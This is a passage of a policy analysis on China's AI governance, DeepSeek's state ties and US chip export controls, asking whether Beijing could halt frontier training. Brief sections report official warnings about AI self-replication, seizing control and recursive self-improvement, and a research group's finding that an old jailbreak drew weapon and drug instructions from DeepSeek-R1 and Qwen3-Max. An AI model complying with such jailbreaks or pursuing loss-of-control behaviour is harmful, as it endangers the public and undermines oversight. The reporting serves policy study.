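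*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Many promises match, some nearly word for word. However, the Chinese text omits the Seoul commitments that matter most for a halt. The companies in Seoul promised to define red lines, levels of risk they would not cross, and in the extreme not to develop a model at all if they could not keep it below them. Singer thinks the Chinese drafters may have found red lines too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it would not repeat the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

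One Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments, promising on paper to stop under some conditions. Elmgren and colleagues report that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that never refused to help build software exploits in CAISI's tests.

Compliance with the Chinese promises is harder to judge. The association restated them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, and DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A reader who commented under the article by Elmgren and colleagues called the point about DeepSeek misleading, because the second text was a work plan for the alliance that companies had not yet had reason to sign. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month, in self-reported accounts,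 how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The 2024 commitments may still become binding. The same alliance produced a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became the basis of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If officials follow that path again, the resulting regulation would cover testing and disclosure, since the commitments contain no threshold at which a company must stop.

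### Three versions of a governance framework

The national cybersecurity standards committee, which also wrote the filing standard, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The first version divided risks into those from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms and poisoned data, and those from its use. Near the end of the list, it described a future in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and proposed grading risks by severity.

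The update of 14 September 2026, drafted under the CAC's guidance, went further. It said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. It added that whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

Two days earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had warned of the same danger in an essay calling for a slower pace, and Chinese state media and the foreign ministry had rejected his call. The committee could hardly have written its update in two days, so it must have reached its view of recursive self-improvement separately. This makes the passage stronger evidence of what Chinese specialists think. The CAC would also not have let the passage appear if the subject were taboo.

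The framework is guidance, however, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Urging developers to be vigilant about self-improvement is also a much weaker step than limiting how they use AI in their own research. To set such limits, officials would at least have to learn which companies let their models write training code or design experiments, and the 2023 rules exempt this kind of in-house work.

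### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry wanted a common testing platform to help it comply with the rules. The benchmark would measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Testers would combine automated attacks with human checks to find invented facts, data leaks and ways to bypass a model's refusals.

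The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard also lists 31 risks, which suggests that the centre intends to measure more rigorously what the CAC already asks about. None of the six headings covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would evade its operators, though testers could stretch "value alignment" to include evasion. A benchmark like this could show that a chatbot leaks personal data, but officials who wanted evidence for stopping a training run would need different tests.

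### The national AI law

A law would matter more than any of these documents because it could create duties and penalties for developers and give an agency power to enforce them. Ministries under the State Council usually draft such laws, and the State Council sends them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Bills normally have three readings. The Data Security Law passed about a year after its first reading in 2020.

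The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both included an AI law. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that ministers meant to submit a draft that year. On 16 April 2024, legal scholars from several institutions published their own draft. They proposed a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a licence, while all others would only have to be registered. Under such a system, officials could restrain certain kinds of AI development by withholding licences, as they withheld nuclear approvals in 2011. The scholars aimed to spare most companies the burden of licensing, and the government did not adopt their text.

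No official draft of an AI law appeared in 2024, and the 2025 plan no longer promised to submit one. Zhang Linghan, the scholar who had welcomed the softer 2023 rules, pointed out the contrast with the two earlier plans in an article summarised by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not become a higher priority. The legislature kept "healthy development of AI" as a preparatory project. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) that the legislature was cautious about a comprehensive law while industry was calling for growth and China was competing with the United States in technology.

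In October 2025, lawmakers added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk assessment and safety supervision. The safety commitment echoes the Third Plenum's 2024 call for oversight and puts it into binding law for the first time. But the article gives developers no specific duties.

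The comprehensive AI law was back on the agenda well before the NDRC's announcement drew attention to it in November 2026. In March, the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation. On 11 May, the State Council and the legislature published their plans for the year. The State Council's plan called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. According to Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future of technology?*, this was the first confirmation that the government was preparing such a law.

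The legislature showed less urgency. Its 2026 legislative plan names 15 bills already under review and 19 for a first reading. AI appears only in a third group, alongside laws on blood donation and pharmacists, with an instruction to research and draft legislation and schedule a review as circumstances allow. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman again promised to speed up the law. He said AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily, according to the news site TMTPost (2026).

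On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation, gave the fullest account so far. Caixin (2026) reported that he promised a "basic, comprehensive" law, and safety standards and ethical rules for the entire life of an AI system. He also promised transition periods, guidance to reduce compliance costs, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities.

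The promise to cover the whole life of a system could matter a great deal, because standards for development would apply to models still inside the laboratory, which filing does not cover. If developers had to report incidents, officials might also learn of accidents that only the developer could see. The effect of either measure depends on details that the NDRC has not published, such as whether "incident" includes a model misbehaving during a test.

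The rest of the briefing favoured speed. ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警* reported that Wang described 56,000 smart factories and plans to spread AI through mining, farming and finance. Of the dangers he discussed, he spent the most time on job losses, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots. According to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), the NDRC cares so much about adoption because the national AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

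Scholars whom state media interviewed that summer did not expect lawmakers to rush. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily (2026) that a comprehensive law should wait until lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing rules work. He wanted the law to prioritize innovation and remove obstacles such as unclear rights over training data. But he also wanted filing and security assessment requirements eventually moved from ministry rules into higher-level law, which would make it harder for a ministry to relax them quietly.

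Meanwhile, local governments are experimenting with AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the official magazine Liaowang, described these laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking national safety rules.

By late November 2026 China had no national AI law. The legislative session that ended on 6 November passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). If a bill arrives in 2027 and moves as fast as the Data Security Law did, it could pass in 2028, probably followed by a transition period. The latest rule-making pointed towards more training. Draft guidelines from the National Data Administration would make it easier for companies to obtain data for AI and let those that took reasonable precautions against harmful output argue for reduced liability, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*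 (2026).

### Who is bound by what

| Item | Does it bind anyone? | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum sentence, 2024 | Party and state officials, who must carry it out by 2029 | No, it only asks for a system |
| Xi's statements, 2025 and 2026 | Officials, as political direction | Not by themselves, though they could justify an order |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Nobody | No |
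| Companies' safety commitments, 2024 | The signatories, voluntarily | No, they contain no red lines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Nobody | No |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | Nobody yet | No, and its tests cover other risks |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | State bodies, in general terms | No |
| National AI law | Nobody until it passes | Only if it includes a licence or a power to suspend development |

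The right-hand column understates the leadership's power in one respect. The Politburo Standing Committee can halt a training run without a statute, just as the Party closed the tutoring companies without one. But the leadership lacks information, a weakness that Angela Zhang blamed for the suddenness of the platform crackdown. With a working oversight system, leaders could learn which models each developer was training and whether the results were alarming.

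### Preparation or diplomacy

Sceptics can point out that these things happened largely in front of foreign audiences. The association debuted in Paris and had an English website but no Chinese one. Xi gave his clearest warning at an international conference. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, has described how Beijing has used that conference to promote its approach to AI. On 6 November, the legislature had no AI law to vote on, but it ratified the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's leaders have agreed to an international body for AI more quickly than they have agreed on rules for their own developers.

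Diplomacy explains the association well, but not the sentence about public safety in a domestic reform programme or the warnings to the Politburo and Chinese scientists. A standards committee also would not need to mention recursive self-improvement to please foreigners, especially in the week when state media were accusing American executives of exploiting such fears. Beijing regulated algorithms and chatbots by moving from voluntary pledges and registries to binding rules over several years, and its AI safety documents look like an early stage of the same process.

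The evidence best fits the view that officials are seriously preparing to regulate AI but not to halt its development. They are getting ready to supervise AI in use, where the risks include fraud, data leaks, job losses and children becoming attached to chatbots. The NDRC, whose main task is growth, has become the law's most visible promoter, and its promises of sandboxes and transition periods are aimed at companies that fear being slowed down. Some specialists in the system are thinking about loss of control and have been able to write it into official guidance. But nobody has yet given them staff, the right to enter laboratories, or a threshold above which developers must ask permission.

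The draft law will be the best test of whether this is changing. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, told Legal Daily that such a law should settle who decides each kind of question. If it gives one body the power to inspect models before release and suspend their development, the oversight the plenum asked for will apply to frontier training. If it mainly settles data rights and liability, the decision to halt development will remain with a few leaders who may hear of the danger late.

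## DeepSeek and the commitment to development

DeepSeek may be the company whose training runs China's leaders would find hardest to stop. In under two years it has gone from a hedge fund's side project to a company that investors value at about 600 billion yuan ($90 billion), with state telecom operators among its shareholders. The money and prestige tied up in DeepSeek give the leadership reasons to leave it alone. But the company also needs the state's goodwill, and officials have used that dependence to direct it.

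### How DeepSeek became a national champion

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best OpenAI model then available, and anyone could download it. The same day, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders to comment on the government's annual work report. The invitation must have gone out before R1 appeared, so someone around the premier already thought highly of the company. On 17 February Liang also attended Xi's meeting with leading entrepreneurs, as did Jack Ma, whose share offering regulators had stopped in 2020.

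Local governments and state firms then rushed to adopt R1. The three state telecom operators offered it on their cloud services in early February, and Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models to handle paperwork and residents' requests. The leadership encouraged this, urging local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to Singer and Sheehan. R1 was also easy to adopt because the weights were free and agencies could keep their documents in-house by running it on their own servers. Adopting it was probably also the quickest way for local officials to show that they were paying attention to whom Xi met.

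DeepSeek had taken no outside investment by then, because the hedge fund High-Flyer paid its bills. That changed in 2026, when it raised money twice in about four months:

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest outside investors | Tencent (10 billion) and the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (about 10 billion each), China Mobile and CITIC Securities (about 8 billion each) |
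| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65 per cent | 67.4 per cent |

DeepSeek has not confirmed the size of the second round. The figures come from press reports and company registry records, the latter described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Strong demand let the company raise nearly double its initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

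DeepSeek plans to use its capital to train larger models. It is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Liang told investors that he was aiming for artificial general intelligence and that advancing the technology mattered more to him than making money. The company has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and could list in early 2027.

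### What the state has promised

DeepSeek's rise fits into a larger programme. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its best-known targets are for the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not explain how officials should measure adoption. Officials are also supposed to guard against opaque models, invented facts and discrimination, but the plan sets no numerical targets for these.

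The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) supports both growth and control. The proposals for the plan, which the Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025, call for breakthroughs in the basic theory and core technology of AI, a better supply of computing power and data, and the full implementation of AI Plus. They also call for better laws and ethical rules, and list AI with nuclear and biological security among the fields where China must strengthen its defences. An official who wanted to limit training could cite that passage, but the same proposals call for more computing power.

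| Commitment | Size | What it counts or pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus target for 2027 | Adoption above 70 per cent | Use of AI |
| AI Plus target for 2030 | Adoption above 90 per cent | Use of AI |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | Stakes in AI companies, including DeepSeek |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers, announced in 2025 | 600 million yuan | Discounts on rented computing power |
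| Shenzhen's training vouchers | Up to 500 million yuan a year | Part of the cost of training models |

The AI Plus targets are for how widely people use AI, so a cap on training would conflict with them less than it might seem. A city that has built R1 into its offices could keep using it if DeepSeek stopped training, and officials could go a long way towards 70 per cent with existing models. The later target would be harder to reach with those models, because agents that can do useful work unsupervised probably need better models than those of 2026. A cap would conflict more directly with the investment fund and the vouchers, which pay for the training it would stop.

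### How these commitments obstruct a halt

Targets shape what local officials do because their careers depend on meeting them. A mayor can report how many departments use AI, but has nothing to report when an accident doesn't happen. China Media Project argues that provincial governments have often neglected safety rules to meet the central government's economic goals, citing the environmental rules they flouted throughout the 1990s and 2000s. It sees the same pattern in self-driving cars. In late 2025, a test vehicle from the bike-sharing company Hello ran over two pedestrians in a city in Hunan province. Hello had entered the self-driving business about six months earlier and planned to have 70,000 vehicles on the road by 2027.

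The pollution record is much better evidence than the crash. It covers two decades and most of the country, while the account of the crash doesn't show that Hunan officials waived a rule to please Beijing. But from 2013 the central government judged provincial leaders on air quality, and the air became much cleaner. The Party used the same method to enforce the tutoring ban. Targets therefore obstruct restraint only while the leadership measures adoption but not safety. If it judged officials on compliance with a training cap, the same system would help enforce the cap.

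Competition between provinces makes restraint unlikely to begin locally. Singer and Sheehan describe how provinces and cities responded to the 2017 national AI plan with research parks and generous subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. A city that imposed strict limits on its developers would risk losing them to a more lenient neighbour. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, has little reason to want the company to slow down. Inner Mongolia, one of several regions that have reportedly offered to cut the power bills of data centres using Chinese chips by up to half, is similarly unlikely to want its data centres idle.

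A national order would remove provinces' fear of losing out to a neighbour. But the central government would still need provincial officials to enforce it, and some of them would be inspecting companies they had spent years courting.

State investors supplied more than a fifth of DeepSeek's second funding round, or over 21 billion yuan, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The officials who approved the investment would have to explain the loss if development stopped, so it could also discourage a decision to stop, even though in theory money already spent should not matter. The sum is modest next to the planned cost of the reactor upgrades after Fukushima.

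The indirect exposure is larger because Chinese chipmakers need customers that buy in huge quantities. Two chipmakers, SMIC and CXMT, became DeepSeek shareholders in its second funding round, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. A long pause in training would cut demand for Huawei's AI chips while Beijing is trying to build an industry around them, so even officials with no stake in DeepSeek might oppose one.

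The stock market will matter more once the leading developers are listed. Investors now value DeepSeek alone at more than the tutoring companies lost in the week after the 2021 ban. Many of the investors who lost money then were foreigners, whereas a Shanghai listing would put DeepSeek's shares in the hands of Chinese savers, whose losses the leadership would find harder to ignore. Moonshot also hopes to list in early 2027, and Z.ai has already listed. A halt would therefore probably be easier for the leadership before DeepSeek and Moonshot list than afterwards.

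A stock market listing might also make it harder to halt training quietly, because listed companies must disclose events that could move their share price. But Chinese rules let them withhold state secrets, and Beijing could classify an order to stop training as one.

Jobs are a weak obstacle, at least at the developers themselves. DeepSeek had about 130 employees in early 2025, according to The Decoder.

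Prestige may be the strongest obstacle to restraint, though it is difficult to measure. China Media Project notes that the 2017 plan named China's international standing as the main benefit of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI could have a "lead goose effect", a reference to the goose that sets the flock's course. R1 was the first Chinese model to convince much of the world that China might lead in AI.

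In July 2026, a transcript spread online in which Liang reportedly discussed China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. DeepSeek then suspended its fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports, according to *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral* (The Business Times, 2026). Nobody has verified the transcript, and there is no sign that officials ordered the suspension. But if a founder's private remarks about the lag could disrupt a deal of that size, a public order that made the lag longer would be a serious embarrassment.

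The State Council froze new railway projects after the Wenzhou crash despite the prestige of rail, but the freeze did not let a foreign rival pull ahead.

### Why a champion might be easier to command

The obstacles so far are reasons why leaders might not want to halt DeepSeek. Its status as a national champion, a company the state favours in order to build national strength, may make it easier for them to halt it if they decided to.

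DeepSeek is unusually easy for China's leadership to influence because Liang controls it and owns two-thirds of it. Most outside investors have no vote, according to World Journal, and the terms of the second round left them almost no room to negotiate. The exception is the national fund, which has voting rights. If Xi wanted DeepSeek to stop a training run, Liang could agree to it, and no board or group of shareholders could overrule him. Restraining thousands of small developers would be much harder.

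China's drive for self-reliance in chips is mainly a development policy, but it is also making DeepSeek's computing power easier for Beijing to control. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese inspectors cannot go. A cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia will draw its power from a Chinese grid, so officials could switch it off. Liang told investors that doing more of DeepSeek's training on Huawei chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

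Dependence on the state also makes companies cautious. DeepSeek needs official approval to list its shares, to offer its services to the public and to license its technology abroad. Liang knows that regulators halted Ant Group's listing in 2020 after Jack Ma publicly criticized them.

This argument is weakened by the fact that closeness to the state also gives DeepSeek influence over it. A founder who meets the premier can explain the downsides of a pause, and DeepSeek's shareholders now include some of the most powerful companies in China. DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 filing standard. The Ministry of Railways was closer to the state than any private company could be, and that did not make it safer. Liang's ambitions also complicate the argument. Regulators could threaten Ma's fortune, but a founder who cares more about general intelligence than money has more to lose from a ban on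 training than from a fine.

### What officials have asked of DeepSeek

The orders actually issued are better evidence than either argument, and most of them concern DeepSeek's staff. Soon after R1 appeared, High-Flyer began holding key researchers' passports to stop them leaving the country without approval, according to a report in The Information that NDTV relayed. Outsiders could not tell at the time whether the company or the government had decided this. Chinese authorities were also warning leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States.

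By May 2026 the government's role was much clearer. Agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they needed permission to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms this way, but extending the practice to private companies was unusual. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September they widened the rule to include the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect that month also let the authorities bar people who endanger China's industrial or technological security from leaving the country.

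Part of the background was Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal, and the authorities reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that regulators had also told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse American investment unless they had explicit approval. An NDRC spokesman denied in May that the government had ever required companies to reject foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*. He added that such investment must not harm national security, a condition compatible with much of what Bloomberg described.

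The travel rules are strong evidence that Beijing can control its AI industry. In about 18 months, officials went from warnings to a permit system that reached executives' families, mostly through private notices to the people concerned. The rules may also hurt development by pushing ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. So Beijing will accept some damage to the AI industry for the sake of security, but here security means protecting Chinese know-how to help China catch up.

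The travel system could nevertheless help a safety regulator. To build it, officials had to identify the people essential to frontier AI at each company. Anyone who wanted to inspect a laboratory or enforce a pause would start by talking to the same people.

In September 2026 the CAC tested DeepSeek's obedience in another way. Anthropic had published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models on a large scale. It alleged that DeepSeek had secretly passed its users' requests to Claude in more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July, and that Moonshot had done so in more than 23 million between May and July. One example involved engineers working on a case-management system for a city police force. The CAC summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China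 Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) reported that the CAC also sent officials to their offices to question executives and staff.

The investigation confirms that the CAC can walk into a leading developer within days. But officials had screened DeepSeek's investors and tracked its researchers' travel, and they still seem to have learned from an American competitor that police data might be leaving the country through DeepSeek's servers. If they missed that, they could easily miss an alarming result in an internal test, which leaves far less of a trace than millions of messages to a foreign company.

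DeepSeek also lost little favour over the investigation. State investors joined its second funding round the next month. Days after the round closed, ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had also registered under the government's proposed new export rules.

Beijing's push for less reliance on American chips is the only known official wish that would have made DeepSeek's models worse in the short run, and the company did not fully comply with it. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, DeepSeek tried Huawei's and other Chinese chips for its new flagship model, found the results too poor and returned to Nvidia for some of the training, allegedly using smuggled chips. The national AI fund invested in the company a few months later. Officials presumably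 preferred a strong model trained partly on American chips to a weak one trained only on Chinese chips. This is only one case, and it concerned industrial policy, but it is the closest thing to a choice between following an official instruction and making progress at the frontier, and progress took priority.

Safety is missing from these demands. In late 2025 China Media Project found that a simple, years-old trick could make both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max give instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI had closed the same loophole long before, and it terminated the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. These were informal tests by a small research group, but DeepSeek's own technical papers report successful attacks at up to three times the rate of comparable models. DeepSeek says a separate risk control system solves the problem, but the researchers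 got their results on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

Fixing this problem would have been a very small burden for DeepSeek compared with pausing training, and its users would hardly have noticed. No public report describes an official order to fix it. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the problem extended beyond DeepSeek and beyond 2025.

DeepSeek's obedience on passports and data is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a cap on training, or of whether anyone would order one. Short of a cap, the most informative step would be an order to delay a finished model until it passed a test for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek would lose a few months of revenue and some pride, and the order would show whether officials were willing to accept either loss for the sake of safety. Such a delay is becoming harder to order. Huawei's training chips and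 the Inner Mongolia data centre will give Beijing more control over what DeepSeek trains, but by the time they are fully running, the company may have millions of Chinese shareholders who could lose money from a delay.

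## US chip export controls and Beijing's own curbs on chip purchases

Beijing wants DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips largely because Washington has limited the supply of better ones for four years. A developer that is short of chips trains fewer and smaller models, so the American controls already slow China's frontier without any order from the Party. Chinese leaders could decide that a formal limit would therefore sacrifice little, but they could also refuse to hold back companies that a rival is already holding back. Since 2025, Chinese officials have also kept out many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell.

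### From the first controls to the H20

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to buyers in China. Nvidia, which dominates the market, designed slower chips that fell just below the limits. A year later Washington tightened the limits and stopped Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates. Many therefore began renting computing power in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It was far slower than Nvidia's best chips at training but good at inference, which means running a finished model.

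In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which in practice banned it. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which reportedly angered Chinese leaders.

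Officials in Beijing then made the H20 hard to buy. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had back doors, hidden functions that would let someone track it or switch it off remotely. The CAC noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the CAC published no evidence of any. Over the following weeks officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, especially for government work. In September the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that regulators also told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic chips.

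### The H200 decisions

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 and useful for training. The Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026, under which officials would review each application individually instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, buyers had to pass screening, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and Washington charged a 25 per cent tariff. None of these conditions concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train.

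Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this included Hong Kong as well as the mainland. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under import licences issued case by case. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

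The US side of the count comes from a House committee report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Chinese side comes from unnamed people and earlier press reports cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

| Step | H200s and equivalent chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked Washington for permission to sell | More than 3.4 million |
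| Washington had approved, by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing was prepared to let companies buy for training, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Stock in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, November | About 600,000 |
| Several large internet companies had each received, by November | About 10,000 |

The estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Kessler had said that hardly any had arrived there by mid-July, so nearly all of them would have had to arrive later. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of these licensed products for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Some of the stock may have come through other sellers, or the estimate may be too high. The claim that Beijing was withholding large-scale approval is better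 supported, because it is consistent with the import licences and the small deliveries.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and excluded them from its sales forecast, but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* called this a notable shift for a company that had fought for years to sell there.

The day before, Washington had moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that officials count linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips across sites. ChinaTalk's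 *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster by frontier standards. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States or computing used only to recommend content. The exemption for recommending content could be a large gap if officials interpret it broadly. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

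### How short of computing power Chinese developers are

The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ by October 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 25 times as much as the largest Chinese runs. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap equals about two years of growth. These are outside estimates, since developers rarely publish the numbers. Newer American models may have used more than Grok 4.

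Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only seven months on average, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies made distillation harder during 2026, at about the same time as Washington moved to restrict rented chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation mostly delay post-training, the refinement that goes into interim releases, while limits on rented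 chips affect pre-training, the first stage of building a new flagship, which needs very large clusters.

ChinaTalk's model of the rental market suggests that the second effect could be large. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing but a third of what is suitable for frontier training, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Most of the overseas capacity it could trace to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. In the model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would set back China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set it back by five to six months. How much the rule will stop depends on enforcement and smuggling, which are hard to predict, and a delay in computing may not delay capability by the same amount.

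Company insiders describe similar delays. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. According to the same report, Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and might now release it in early 2027 or later.

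These accounts call for some caution because their sources are unnamed, and companies that want Beijing to release more Nvidia chips have a reason to describe the shortage as severe. The new rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was late. One source partly blamed the delay on stronger safeguards against distillation. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects the rule to hit Moonshot and Alibaba harder than developers that combine Nvidia and domestic chips in China.

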